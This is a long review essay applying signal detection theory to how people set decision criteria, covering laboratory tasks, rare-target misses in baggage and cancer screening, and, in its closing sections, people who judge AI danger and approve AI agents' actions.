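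Models of learning can also produce criteria that stop short of the extremes, without assuming that people want to be right. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* describes a learner that moves its criterion only after rewarded answers. The more extreme the criterion already is, the smaller the steps that make it more extreme, so the criterion eventually settles. Such a learner wouldn't by itself explain why people respond differently to payoffs and base rates. If its steps were proportional to the size of the reward, payoffs of three to one would shift its criterion as much as base rates of three to one.

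### When nobody says which answers were right

Zheng and colleagues' participants never learned whether an answer was right, yet they still shifted their criteria less for payoffs than for base rates. Comparing their shifts under reward cues and likelihood cues gives an accuracy weight between 0.48 and 0.63, about the same as in the laboratory's experiments with feedback, although these figures are rough because the likelihood cues were overstated. People therefore seem to come to the task already caring about accuracy, rather than caring only because of correct-answer feedback.

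Those participants are harder to reconcile with the other half of the combined theory. They received no feedback, so they couldn't try different criteria to find where the reward function becomes flat. Yet they shifted their criteria a long way in response to likelihood cues, and used the same criteria in both halves of the experiment. They must have arrived at those criteria by reasoning from the cues or by habit. The theory can still describe the criteria they used, but not as the result of learning from rewards.

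Kantner and colleagues' recognition experiment, which used very similar computer-generated figures, compared students with and without feedback about correct answers. The students shifted their criteria by nearly the same amount for payoffs and base rates, which implies an accuracy weight close to 0, or about 0.2 after allowing for the larger optimal shift for payoffs. Feedback roughly doubled both shifts but left the implied weight almost unchanged. If feedback made people care more about accuracy, the weight should have risen. The weight may have been low because sensitivity was very low, so the students had little accuracy to lose.

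In the same study's security-patrol task, though, feedback did seem to lead people to favour accuracy, because it made them miss more suspects even when a miss was the more serious error.

Layher and colleagues' face-recognition groups are the clearest exception to COBRA. They shifted their criteria further for payoffs than for base rates, which no accuracy weight between 0 and 1 can produce. Only the payoff group could earn money for good performance, and this may have reduced its concern with accuracy. But COBRA does not readily explain the results of *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*, in which the same six observers did both the base-rate and payoff tasks and also came closer to the optimum for payoffs.

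### Wanting to be right as a distorted value

Curved utility also makes people respond less to payoffs than to base rates. But it doesn't explain why feedback would matter, since three points are worth the same whatever feedback follows the answer. It also can't explain why people shift by a larger fraction of the optimal amount when d′ is higher.

A wish to be right could be a value in its own right. Suppose that being correct feels as good as earning an extra b cents, whichever category the answer belongs to. With payoffs of 3 cents and 1 cent, the best criterion for that person is

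β = (3 + b) / (1 + b)

If being right is worth an extra 3.8 cents to someone (b = 3.8 cents), their β would be 1.42, the median in the dot task at d′ = 1. They would be an ideal observer for their own values, so they would gain nothing by changing their criterion. Adding b to equal payoffs leaves them equal, so b would not change the response to base rates.

This version and the weighted average predict different effects of raising the stakes. If payoffs become six times as large and b stays the same, the person's β should rise to about 2.2, which at d′ = 1 would reduce their shortfall from 0.75 to 0.30. The 2003 experiment multiplied the payoffs by six in half of its sessions, and the average shortfall fell only from 0.58 to 0.51. The combined theory comes closer, predicting a drop of about 0.06 with the slope and weight from the dot task. So if people value being right, that value seems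 to grow with the stakes instead of staying at a fixed number of cents.

The same experiment also subtracted a point from every payoff in some sessions (six points when the stakes were higher). Correct answers then earned 2 points or nothing, and every error lost 1 point. This left the optimal criterion and the slope of the reward function unchanged, but at d′ = 1 the average shortfall grew from 0.73 to 0.80. The researchers had expected losses to make people more concerned about errors. Loss aversion would also increase the shortfall. If losses counted twice as much as gains, the effective payoff ratio would be 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A smaller distortion would be enough to account for the data. With an accuracy weight of about one half, losses would need to count only roughly a quarter more than gains.

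## Rare and costly signals in inspection, screening and diagnosis

Most of the evidence so far comes from volunteers who judged dots, tones or faces for small sums of money. People who inspect products, search luggage or read medical images have far more practice, and their mistakes can hurt somebody, so they might set their criteria better. This is difficult to check because nobody knows the exact distributions of evidence in real X-rays, and people disagree about how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. The studies that come closest to comparing inspectors with a calculated optimum therefore use simulated versions of the job.

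### Inspectors and dentists

In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, Chi and Drury had ten people inspect computer-generated integrated circuits and accept or reject them according to the numbers printed on them. They varied the proportion of defective circuits and the payoffs, and tested five models of how an inspector might choose the best criterion. In the best-fitting model, people maximise expected utility but adjust their criterion too little. This model also tended to fit best for people classed as accurate on the Matching Familiar Figures Test, in which people look for the exact copy of a drawing among near copies. Careful observers therefore seem to under-adjust too, although ten people are too few to be sure.

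Meyer and Kuchar list similar results from a 1969 study of industrial inspection, from military target detection, and from Mobley and Goldstein's 1978 study of how payoffs affect the reading of dental X-rays.

Later work with dentists shows how hard it is to locate the optimal criterion. In *Variation in restorative treatment decisions*, 20 dentists looked at 15 pairs of simulated X-rays and said which teeth they would fill, making 7,200 decisions. The researchers then cut the teeth open and examined them under a microscope. At the strictest threshold, the dentists' average hit rate for decay that had reached the dentine was 26%. Their criterion could be far too strict or about right, depending on how much worse it is to leave such decay alone than to drill a healthy tooth.

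### What an alarm should do to the criterion

With an alarm, researchers can test for under-adjustment without knowing what anybody values. As in the earlier example with the warning light, the observer needs a lenient criterion when the alarm sounds and a strict one when it stays silent. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, the optimal distance between them is

ln β(silence) − ln β(alarm) = ln{[H × (1 − F)] / [F × (1 − H)]}

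where H and F are the alarm's own hit and false-alarm rates. The base rate, the payoffs and the observer's d′ don't appear in the formula because they affect both criteria equally. In the warning-light example, the distance is 1.63.

This rules out several explanations for why the two criteria might be too close together. Curved utility, a wish to be right or a mistaken belief about the base rate would misplace both criteria but leave the correct distance between them. The distance will be too small if the person underrates the alarm or, as in Kubovy's account, exaggerates the strength of their own evidence.

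People keep the two criteria too close together. In a 1974 study by Ingleby, which Meyer and Kuchar describe, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely to have occurred. Across three experiments that varied the sound and the cue's threshold and accuracy, participants changed their criteria with the cue, but clearly less than they should have. The exception was when the cue was very accurate. Participants then seemed to rely on it and pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still the better guide.

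Murrell found the same shortfall in 1977 when people looked for one longer line among 16. The cue helped them only if it also showed where to look. In two studies from 2001, participants ran a simulated production process with a red or green warning light. They gave the light more weight when it was more accurate, though generally not enough. They also kept responding to a light that was unrelated to the state of the process. Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) had people sort items into intact and faulty, and again found that they responded too weakly to the cues. Making the items harder to see did not change this response.

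Overall, people give good aids too little weight and useless ones too much, as if they thought every aid was moderately reliable. Meyer and Kuchar report the direction of these errors but not their size, so nobody can compare them with the percentages from the laboratory tasks.

Shifting too little in response to an aid can be worse than an ordinary misplaced criterion, because the person and the aid together can be less accurate than the aid alone. If signal and noise are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally bad, an aid with a d′ of 2 is right 84.1% of the time, and a person with a d′ of 1 working alone is right 69% of the time. If the person combines their own evidence perfectly with the aid's alarm or silence, they are right 84.8% of the time. If they shift their criterion only half as far as they should between alarm and silence, they are right 82.3% of the time. They have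 to make about 70% of the warranted shift to match the aid.

### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

The base rate of targets is far lower in airport security and cancer screening than in most laboratory tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied how this affects people's errors. Untrained observers searched for tools among overlapping, partly transparent pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The pictures stayed on the screen until the observer answered, unlike the brief signals in the vigilance tasks that Balakrishnan analysed. Each experiment with rare targets needed about 2,000 trials because a shorter one would have included only a handful of targets.

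Observers missed about four times as many targets when the proportion of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) put the usual miss rate at 30% to 40% when targets appear on 1% or 2% of trials. False alarms also become less common, as expected if the criterion becomes stricter. Wolfe's group confirmed this in 2007 with guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays.

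Wolfe and Van Wert later tested the opposite extreme, in which 98% of bags contained a target. According to their abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), observers became more lenient and raised more false alarms. But they did not answer "yes" any faster, whereas observers who see few targets answer "no" faster. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that observers use two thresholds. One is the criterion, which determines how much an object has to look like a weapon, and the other determines how long they search before giving up. A person who gives up early can miss a weapon they would have recognised at once.

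Some misses occur because people who press the "no" key hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it even when they have seen a target. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff eliminated the effect of rarity by letting people correct their last answer. But according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, this option made only a marginal difference in harder searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Horowitz that attributed the effect of rarity mainly to the criterion and not to d′.

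Searchers are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A strict criterion is one possible reason, but players also had much less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

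### Experts miss rare targets too

Because radiologists can't read thousands of cases in an afternoon for an experiment, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary work over many months, with the radiologists' consent. Radiologists also read the 100 cases as a set, in which cancer was obviously common. They missed 12% of the cancers in the set and 30% of the same cancers in their ordinary work, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study.

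Evans, Wolfe and others had obtained a similar result in 2011 with cytologists, who look for signs of cervical cancer in images of cells. The cytologists missed a larger share of the abnormal images when only 2% or 5% of all the images were abnormal than when half were. The miss rate was 30% rather than 17% in Boston, and 42% rather than 27% in South Wales. The two groups saw different images, so their miss rates can't be compared with each other.

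Airport screeners also show the prevalence effect. Godwin (2009) found it in working screeners, and Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found it in new recruits (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013).

If d′ is the same at both base rates, the change in the miss rate shows how far the criterion moved, and in these results it moved only a little. The results therefore fit under-adjustment, though they look like the reverse because experts seem to respond too strongly to rarity. The table compares the shift with the one that the change in base rate warrants, assuming a d′ of 2. For mammography, it uses the Association for Psychological Science's range of 0.5% to 1% for the base rate in ordinary work.

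| Readers | Misses, half abnormal | Misses, few abnormal | Shift in c | Optimal shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytologists, Boston | 17% | 30% | 0.43 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 27% | 42% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 12% | 30% | 0.65 | 2.3 to 2.6 |

By this estimate, the experts made 20–30% of the warranted shift. Assuming a d′ of 3 raises the estimate to 30–45%. If they missed some of the rare targets because they stopped searching too soon, their criteria shifted even less than estimated.

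The seriousness of a miss doesn't affect this comparison if it is the same at both base rates, because it then moves both optimal criteria equally. That is a reasonable assumption for the cytologists, who judged test images throughout. It is more doubtful for the radiologists, who had good reason to shift less because a miss could harm a patient in their ordinary work but not in the test set.

### When a missed target is a mistake

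When targets are rare, a screener who maximizes accuracy will miss most of them. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon and that the screener's d′ is 2. The table shows the results at four criterion positions.

| Position of the criterion | c | Weapons missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm | −0.36 | 9% | 2,550 |
| Neutral | 0 | 16% | 1,555 |
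| Where people miss 30% | 0.48 | 30% | 686 |
| Optimal if the two errors are equally bad | 1.95 | 83% | 16 |

A screener who misses 30% of the weapons has shifted the criterion only a quarter of the way from neutral to the point that minimizes errors. That criterion would be optimal if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the criterion should be on the lenient side of neutral, and the screener should accept almost four times as many false alarms.

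So people can miss too many rare targets without overreacting to rarity. The screener in this example responds too little to the base rate but also gives too little weight to the harm from a miss, and the second mistake matters more. We would expect this from laboratory tasks in which people adjust less to payoffs than to base rates.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for real screening, where fewer false alarms do not easily outweigh a few more missed cancers. It also suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of all screening errors, because the 30% miss rate in the hospital was within the range usually estimated for breast screening. This estimate is rough because the radiologists' cases were fairly subtle cancers. Eliminating those misses would also mean recalling more healthy women.

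### Widening the category instead

In 2018, Levari and colleagues published results that seem to contradict these findings. In one of their experiments, described in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people saw dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. As the proportion of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people became more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. Levari's group found the same effect with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. In each case, people became more lenient as examples became rare, when they should if anything have become stricter.

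Levari's participants never learned whether they were right, whereas the observers in Wolfe's baggage experiment did. Lyu and colleagues therefore tested 60 people online with and without feedback, and analysed the data of 51. After 200 trials, the proportion of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People became stricter about what they called blue if they received feedback, and more lenient if they did not. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. In a pilot experiment, the effect had been twice as large with feedback (1.2 standard deviations) as without it (0.6).

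Another 48 people did the same task with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made them stricter as rounded shapes became rare. People who started without feedback became more lenient, but those who had already done the task with feedback kept roughly the strict criterion they had just learned when the feedback was removed.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can track. Without feedback, people can only track how often they give each answer. When they notice they are saying "blue" less often, they may suspect they have become too strict and compensate. With feedback, they can see their errors, most of which are now false alarms, so they become stricter. The behaviour without feedback resembles rate matching by someone who doesn't know the base rate has changed.

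It is therefore not evidence about how people use a base rate they know. The colour task also has no optimum to compare their judgements with. The blue and purple halves of the range don't overlap, so apart from errors of colour vision people have no reason to move the boundary, and without feedback they have to decide for themselves where it is.

Later visual search experiments found a similar effect of feedback but less widening. In the conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reports on people who looked for a letter T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. When targets were rare rather than common, the 106 people given feedback missed a larger share of them and gave up sooner. The 98 people given no feedback missed no more than when targets were common, but raised more false alarms.

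Caruso and colleagues review similar comparisons in more realistic tasks. People watching for road hazards missed a larger share of them when they were rare, but only if they got feedback. The same was true of novices and experts looking for blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell. In both tasks, withholding feedback removed the shift toward a stricter criterion but did not produce a reliable shift toward a more lenient one. Lyu and colleagues mention the same result for fingerprint examiners.

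In the experiments other than the mammography study, feedback may matter mainly because it is the only way to learn the base rate. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which the researchers reached this conclusion. Radiologists seldom find out quickly whether they were right, but they know from their training and experience that few women in a screening programme have cancer. This may be why they still missed more cancers in the mammography study when cancer was rare.

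### Bursts of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe's group tried to help people miss fewer rare targets. These included having two people search together, forcing observers to slow down, and adding other, more common targets. Only one method helped. Observers who did short blocks with many targets and full feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

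The false alarms suggest that the bursts make people more willing to report a target without improving their d′. Caruso and colleagues explain that observers estimate how common targets are from the blocks with feedback, and keep expecting that rate afterwards. So the method works by giving people a false impression of the base rate. Using it makes sense if they also give too little weight to the consequences of a miss, because the two errors then partly cancel.

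Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tried the method on newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays, only the fourth of which contained many. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the fifth set came last. Nobody has shown how long the effect lasts over a working day.

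Other ways of making targets seem common have worked less well. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, the overall number of targets stayed the same while one type became rarer than the other, and people missed more of the rarer type, so adding harmless targets is a poor way to help people find dangerous ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported that inserting test cases into breast screening did not raise the hit rate above that of having two people read every image. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe found that dividing each search into parts did not fix the tendency to miss rare targets.

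In 2012, Schwark and colleagues gave observers false feedback, telling them that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses. The observers then found more of the rare targets and raised more false alarms. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in the summary after each block, and people became too lenient. False feedback therefore has to exaggerate misses by the right amount. Lyu and colleagues doubt that the method would keep working in practice, because people stop trusting information they know is unreliable.

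### Stating the costs

A more honest remedy is to tell people how serious a miss is or to pay them accordingly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when rewards favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect. Payment can reduce the problem, but removing it would probably require rewards out of proportion to the harm a miss does.

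Just reminding people of the stakes seems to do less. In Kantner and colleagues' security patrol task, it did not make students shift their criteria any further. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* makes the same point about radiologists, who have little voluntary control over their response to rarity and can't overcome it by telling themselves the search is important.

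### Ratings and a threshold set by rule

Swets, Dawes and Monahan recommended in 2000 that institutions choose the threshold explicitly. The reader of an X-ray would report only how strong the evidence is, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The hospital would calculate the optimal β from the base rate and the agreed payoffs, find the corresponding rating, and follow up every case at or above it. The reader would no longer set the criterion, so nobody would have to overcome a reluctance to use an extreme one.

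In the dental study, the researchers used the dentists' decisions to plot a curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates, with a point for each attitude towards drilling, from ready to very reluctant. A health service could choose a point on such a curve according to how it weighs misses against false alarms, whatever the individual dentist prefers.

But a rule can't help with a tumour that the reader never looked at, so early stopping remains a problem. The ratings themselves may also change with the base rate. The Boston cytologists rated images on a four-point scale and still missed more abnormal ones when few were abnormal, so they must have given some of those images lower ratings. A cut-off chosen from a test set in which half the cases are abnormal would then be too strict in ordinary work. A hospital would have to set the cut-off from ratings collected at the working base rate, for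 instance by mixing known cases into the daily workload as Evans and colleagues did.

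## Whether people who judge AI danger would under-adjust

Someone judging whether an AI system is dangerous may be in much the same position as the baggage screener described earlier. If dangerous systems are rare and missing one is far worse than a false alarm, the base rate and the payoffs pull the criterion in opposite directions.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that 1% of the systems a judge examines are dangerous, that missing a dangerous one is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a safe one, and that the judge's tests give a d′ of 2. These numbers are only illustrative. With "dangerous" as the "yes" response, the optimal β is 99/1,000, or about 0.10. The ideal judge is lenient and flags a system on fairly weak evidence.

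If a false alarm costs one unit, the expected cost per case is

10 × miss rate + 0.99 × false-alarm rate

| Position of the criterion | β | c | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems flagged | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.10 | −1.16 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.71 |
| Halfway | 0.31 | −0.58 | 5.7% | 34% | 0.91 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 1.74 |
| 75% of the shift for rarity, 30% for cost | 4.0 | 0.69 | 38% | 4.6% | 3.8 |

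The shares in the last row are roughly those that people reached with three-to-one cues in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*. This judge's ln β is 0.75 × ln 99 − 0.30 × ln 1,000, or 1.37, which puts the criterion on the strict side of neutral. The average loss is more than five times the optimum. This judge would do better to flag every system without testing any, for an average loss of 0.99 per case.

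A judge who under-adjusts equally to both considerations does much better. The halfway judge loses only 0.2 units per case compared with the ideal judge, although the halfway judge, too, barely improves on flagging everything.

### Why the last row is speculative

Volunteers in the dot experiment worked with odds of 3 to 1. On a log scale, odds of 99 to 1 are about four times as far from even as that, and a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 is about six times as far. The calculation assumes that people make the same share of the warranted shift at these more extreme values. In the 1967 data that Dusoir read from graphs, the share fell as base rates became more extreme and rose as payoffs became more extreme. If both trends continued, they would move the judge back towards the lenient side.

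The judge ends up stricter than neutral only if the share of the warranted adjustment they make for base rates is more than one and a half times the share they make for payoffs. This was true in the dot experiment, but not in Bohil and Maddox's task at a d′ of 2.16, which is closer to the sensitivity assumed here. A judge with the median shares from that task, 93% for base rates and 74% for payoffs, would have a β of 0.43 and an average loss of 1.06 per case. They would still be lenient, but would do slightly worse than somebody who flagged everything.

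The prediction also depends on why people respond weakly to payoffs. Two explanations fit the median β for payoffs in the same task at a d′ of 1 equally well. People may make only 32% of the shift that payoffs warrant, whatever the payoff ratio, or they may treat being right as a fixed bonus worth 3.8 times the smaller payoff. At a payoff ratio of 1,000 to 1, a miss would seem 9 times as bad as a false alarm under the first explanation and 209 times as bad under the second. If the judge makes 75% of the shift for rarity either way, the loss per case is 3.6 under the first and 0.73 under the second.

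When Maddox's laboratory raised the stakes, it found some evidence against a fixed bonus, but the increase was only sixfold and the ratio stayed at three to one. So the laboratory results fit both a nearly ideal judge and one who misses a third of the dangerous systems.

### Which causes would carry over

A wish to be right would influence people more here than in the laboratory, because the ideal criterion lowers accuracy more. The ideal judge in the illustration judges only 44% of systems correctly, and fewer than 2% of the systems they flag are dangerous. A judge who used the most accurate criterion, c = 2.30, would judge 99% of systems correctly but miss 90% of the dangerous ones. In the three-to-one payoff task at d′ = 1, the best-paying criterion lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

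If judges average the two criteria as Maddox and Bohil proposed, they cross to the strict side once they weight accuracy at more than about one third. The laboratory estimates at similar sensitivity range from 0.20 to 0.44, so they fall on both sides of that figure. People who assess AI systems for a living also have a practical reason to care about accuracy, because colleagues may stop listening to someone whose warnings are nearly always wrong. But a person who thinks "being right" means never letting a catastrophe through would feel no conflict.

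Learning from outcomes would be slow. The judge in the last row of the table misses a dangerous system about once in 265 cases, so they have a 69% chance of missing none in 100 cases. Over those 100 cases, they would raise four or five false alarms. If each error moved their criterion a little, the false alarms would make them even stricter about calling a system dangerous.

But a judge of AI systems may never discover those false alarms. When a developer withholds a system, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Misses are more likely to be discovered, which would push the criterion the other way. People who got no feedback in the experiments with blue dots also became more lenient as blue dots became rare. It is therefore hard to say which way experience would move the criterion, but judges would probably have too little experience to find the optimum.

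Distorted values could shift a judge's criterion substantially. With the curved utility that Ackermann and Landy considered reasonable, a loss of 1,000 feels like 89. A judge who had the base rate right would then aim for a β of 1.11, which is slightly strict. If the judge also weighted probabilities as in Ackermann and Landy's example, odds of 99 to 1 would count as about 10 to 1, and β would fall to 0.11, almost exactly the optimum, because the two distortions happen to cancel at these numbers. Both parameters come from choices about modest sums of money and may not describe how people think about mass harm.

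Overconfidence in the tests is less serious. It shrinks the shift but never reverses it. A judge who overstates every log likelihood ratio by 50%, as in the earlier example of Kubovy's account, would have a β of 0.21 and a loss of 0.79.

Poor tests make a full adjustment much harder to accept. If d′ is 1 instead of 2, the optimal β stays at 0.10 but the optimal c doubles to −2.31, and the ideal judge flags 96% of the safe systems. In Layher and colleagues' payoff group, people hardly moved their criteria when their memories were worse. If judges of AI systems behaved the same way, they would be furthest from the optimal criterion when their tests were least informative.

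### Error costs without a base rate

In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the base rate and the payoffs, so people's criteria can be compared with an optimum. Nobody has set these values for AI danger. People who argue about it often consider only the payoffs and conclude that weak evidence should be enough to justify a delay, because a catastrophe would be so much worse.

Philosophers of science call a general form of this reasoning the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should demand more evidence before accepting a claim when a mistake would do more harm. In his example, a drug maker must be surer that a toxic ingredient is below the lethal level than a factory must be about the quality of its belt buckles. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses signal detection theory to show that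 such arguments are incomplete without a specified base rate.

Kaivanto and Steel's example is a test for tuberculosis with a d′ of 1. They assume that missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio taken from a 1971 study of physicians' judgements. In the United States, where they put the prevalence at 1 in 2,000, the optimal β is 5, which makes the test so strict that it detects only about one case in seven. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where prevalence was 87 in 10,000, the optimal β is 0.28. The test should then detect 96% of cases, even though it also flags 78% of healthy people. They acknowledge that the ratio might differ between the two places, but they hold it constant to isolate the effect of prevalence.

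The same calculation for the AI illustration, still with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, gives these results.

| Dangerous systems | Optimal β | Optimal c | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.009 | −2.36 | 0.04% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | −1.16 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.15 | 56% | 1.6% |

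Two people who agree that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm can still disagree about whether to be strict or lenient, because they may disagree about how rare danger is. If only 1 in 10,000 cases is dangerous, the ideal judge misses more than half of the dangerous cases.

Kaivanto and Steel say the base rate has much more influence than costs, whose effect they think becomes negligible when the signal is very rare. But their own formula gives the two equal weight in setting the position of the criterion. It adds the logarithms of the costs and the odds, so making a miss ten times as costly moves the criterion about as far as making danger ten times as common, however rare danger is.

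Doctors can count cases of tuberculosis to find its prevalence, but nobody has established the true danger of a comparable series of AI systems, and new systems differ from old ones in just the ways that might make them dangerous. The philosopher Heather Douglas doubted that Bayesian methods help in practice when people dispute both the prior probabilities and the meaning of the evidence. People dispute both when they judge AI danger. They can still use signal detection theory to work out what threshold follows from their beliefs, but they can't use it to show that they have under-adjusted unless they first commit to a base rate and a cost ratio.

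The cost ratio is also hard to define, because the cost of a miss is the difference between overlooking a danger and catching it. Kaivanto and Steel explain this with a disease that has no effective treatment. If doctors can do nothing for the patient, a missed diagnosis does little extra harm. Similarly, the figure of 1,000 makes sense only if somebody who recognises a dangerous system can prevent most of the harm.

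Kaivanto and Steel also work backwards from a threshold that people already use to the values that would justify it. At a d′ of 2, the scientific convention of accepting a 5% false-alarm rate implies a β of 3.63. An evaluator who applied that convention to the systems in the illustration would miss 36% of the dangerous ones, almost as many as the judge in the last row of the first table. With 1% of systems dangerous, the convention would be optimal only if a miss were about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. So people could adopt a far too strict criterion without any psychological bias, by following the usual rules of evidence.

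### Interests, groups and single decisions

We can't tell from the backward calculation whether somebody has under-adjusted or has different values. A developer that wrongly holds back a safe system bears most of the cost, in delay and lost sales, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on other people. If a miss is only 25 times as costly to the developer as a false alarm, its optimal β is 99/25, or about 4. Underweighting the costs produced the same criterion in the illustration. An outsider who saw only the decisions could not distinguish the two cases, although explaining the costs more clearly might help a judge who underweights them and would not help a developer that has counted its own costs correctly. Kaivanto and Steel make the same point about medicine, where a diagnostic threshold might reflect the costs to the patient, the clinic or the insurer.

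Groups can be more or less lenient than their members. Suppose that three judges, each with a β of 4, examine a system and make independent errors. If any one of them can stop its release, the group misses 5% of dangerous systems, flags 13% of safe ones and has an expected cost of 0.67, slightly lower than that of a single ideal judge. If all three must agree to stop the release, the group misses 76% of dangerous systems and the expected cost rises to 7.6. The voting rule therefore matters far more in this example than how well each judge adjusts. Real judges would probably read the same test results and make many of the same mistakes, which would bring both costs closer to the 3.8 for one judge.

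Laboratory volunteers also make hundreds of quick decisions, each with a small effect on their earnings, while a developer may decide about a few important systems a year. If the aim is to minimize expected loss, the optimal criterion is the same for one decision as for a thousand. Developers, however, have months to consider a case, can write down the base rate they believe in and can ask someone else to check the arithmetic. Norton and colleagues' observers under-adjusted less when they set the criterion explicitly, which gives some reason to expect deliberation to help. But radiologists and cytologists knew what they were looking for and why it mattered, and their criteria still seemed to move much less than the change in base rate warranted.

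### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Direct evidence about people who oversee AI systems mostly concerns single outputs or actions rather than whole systems. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight. They define the signal as an AI system's error, including an unfair output, and point out that a researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say which reports of unfairness are hits and which are false alarms.

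*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the framework to compare two kinds of AI assistance. In one, analysts test their own hypothesis against evidence the AI supplies. In the other, they evaluate a recommendation the AI has already made. The paper argues that a recommendation changes how much evidence analysts consider sufficient, so the two kinds of assistance can lead to equal performance but different errors.

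*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who make a decision and then see an AI system's recommendation. When the two disagree, accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A person with a strict criterion is reluctant to accept advice, and the optimal criterion depends on how often the AI system is right when it disagrees with the person. To test for under-adjustment with this method, a researcher would need to vary how often the AI system is right in those cases or the penalty for accepting incorrect advice.

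Studies of AI agents come closer to how people judge danger. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by sending email or deleting files. Many agents ask the user to approve an action first, in which case refusing an unsafe action is a hit and refusing a legitimate one is a false alarm.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 such decisions each. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had stated at the start. Some of these violations depended on what the agent had done several steps earlier, so volunteers could not recognise them from the request alone. Each group of 20 volunteers used a different interface. The table gives the signal detection measures, calculated here from the pooled approval rates.

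| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| Details, restriction and a full log in order of time | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.4 |

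The neutral criterion would be optimal if half of the requests were unsafe and both errors were equally bad. All four groups required more evidence than that before calling a request unsafe. The volunteers with the short description behaved as if a needless refusal were 2.6 times as bad as letting a violation through, though few people would say so if asked. Their criterion would also have been optimal if they had thought the errors equally bad and expected only 28% of requests to be unsafe. People who are used to software that mostly works as it should might well expect that.

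The criterion came closer to neutral as the screen showed more information, but people may not have become more cautious. With only a short description, an unsafe request can look exactly like a safe one, and no change of criterion would help anyone catch it. The standard formulas assume that how unsafe requests look follows a bell curve, with a somewhat higher average for unsafe requests than for safe ones, so they can make the criterion appear strict when some unsafe requests are impossible to recognise. The difference between the last two interfaces is also uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that reorganising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8.

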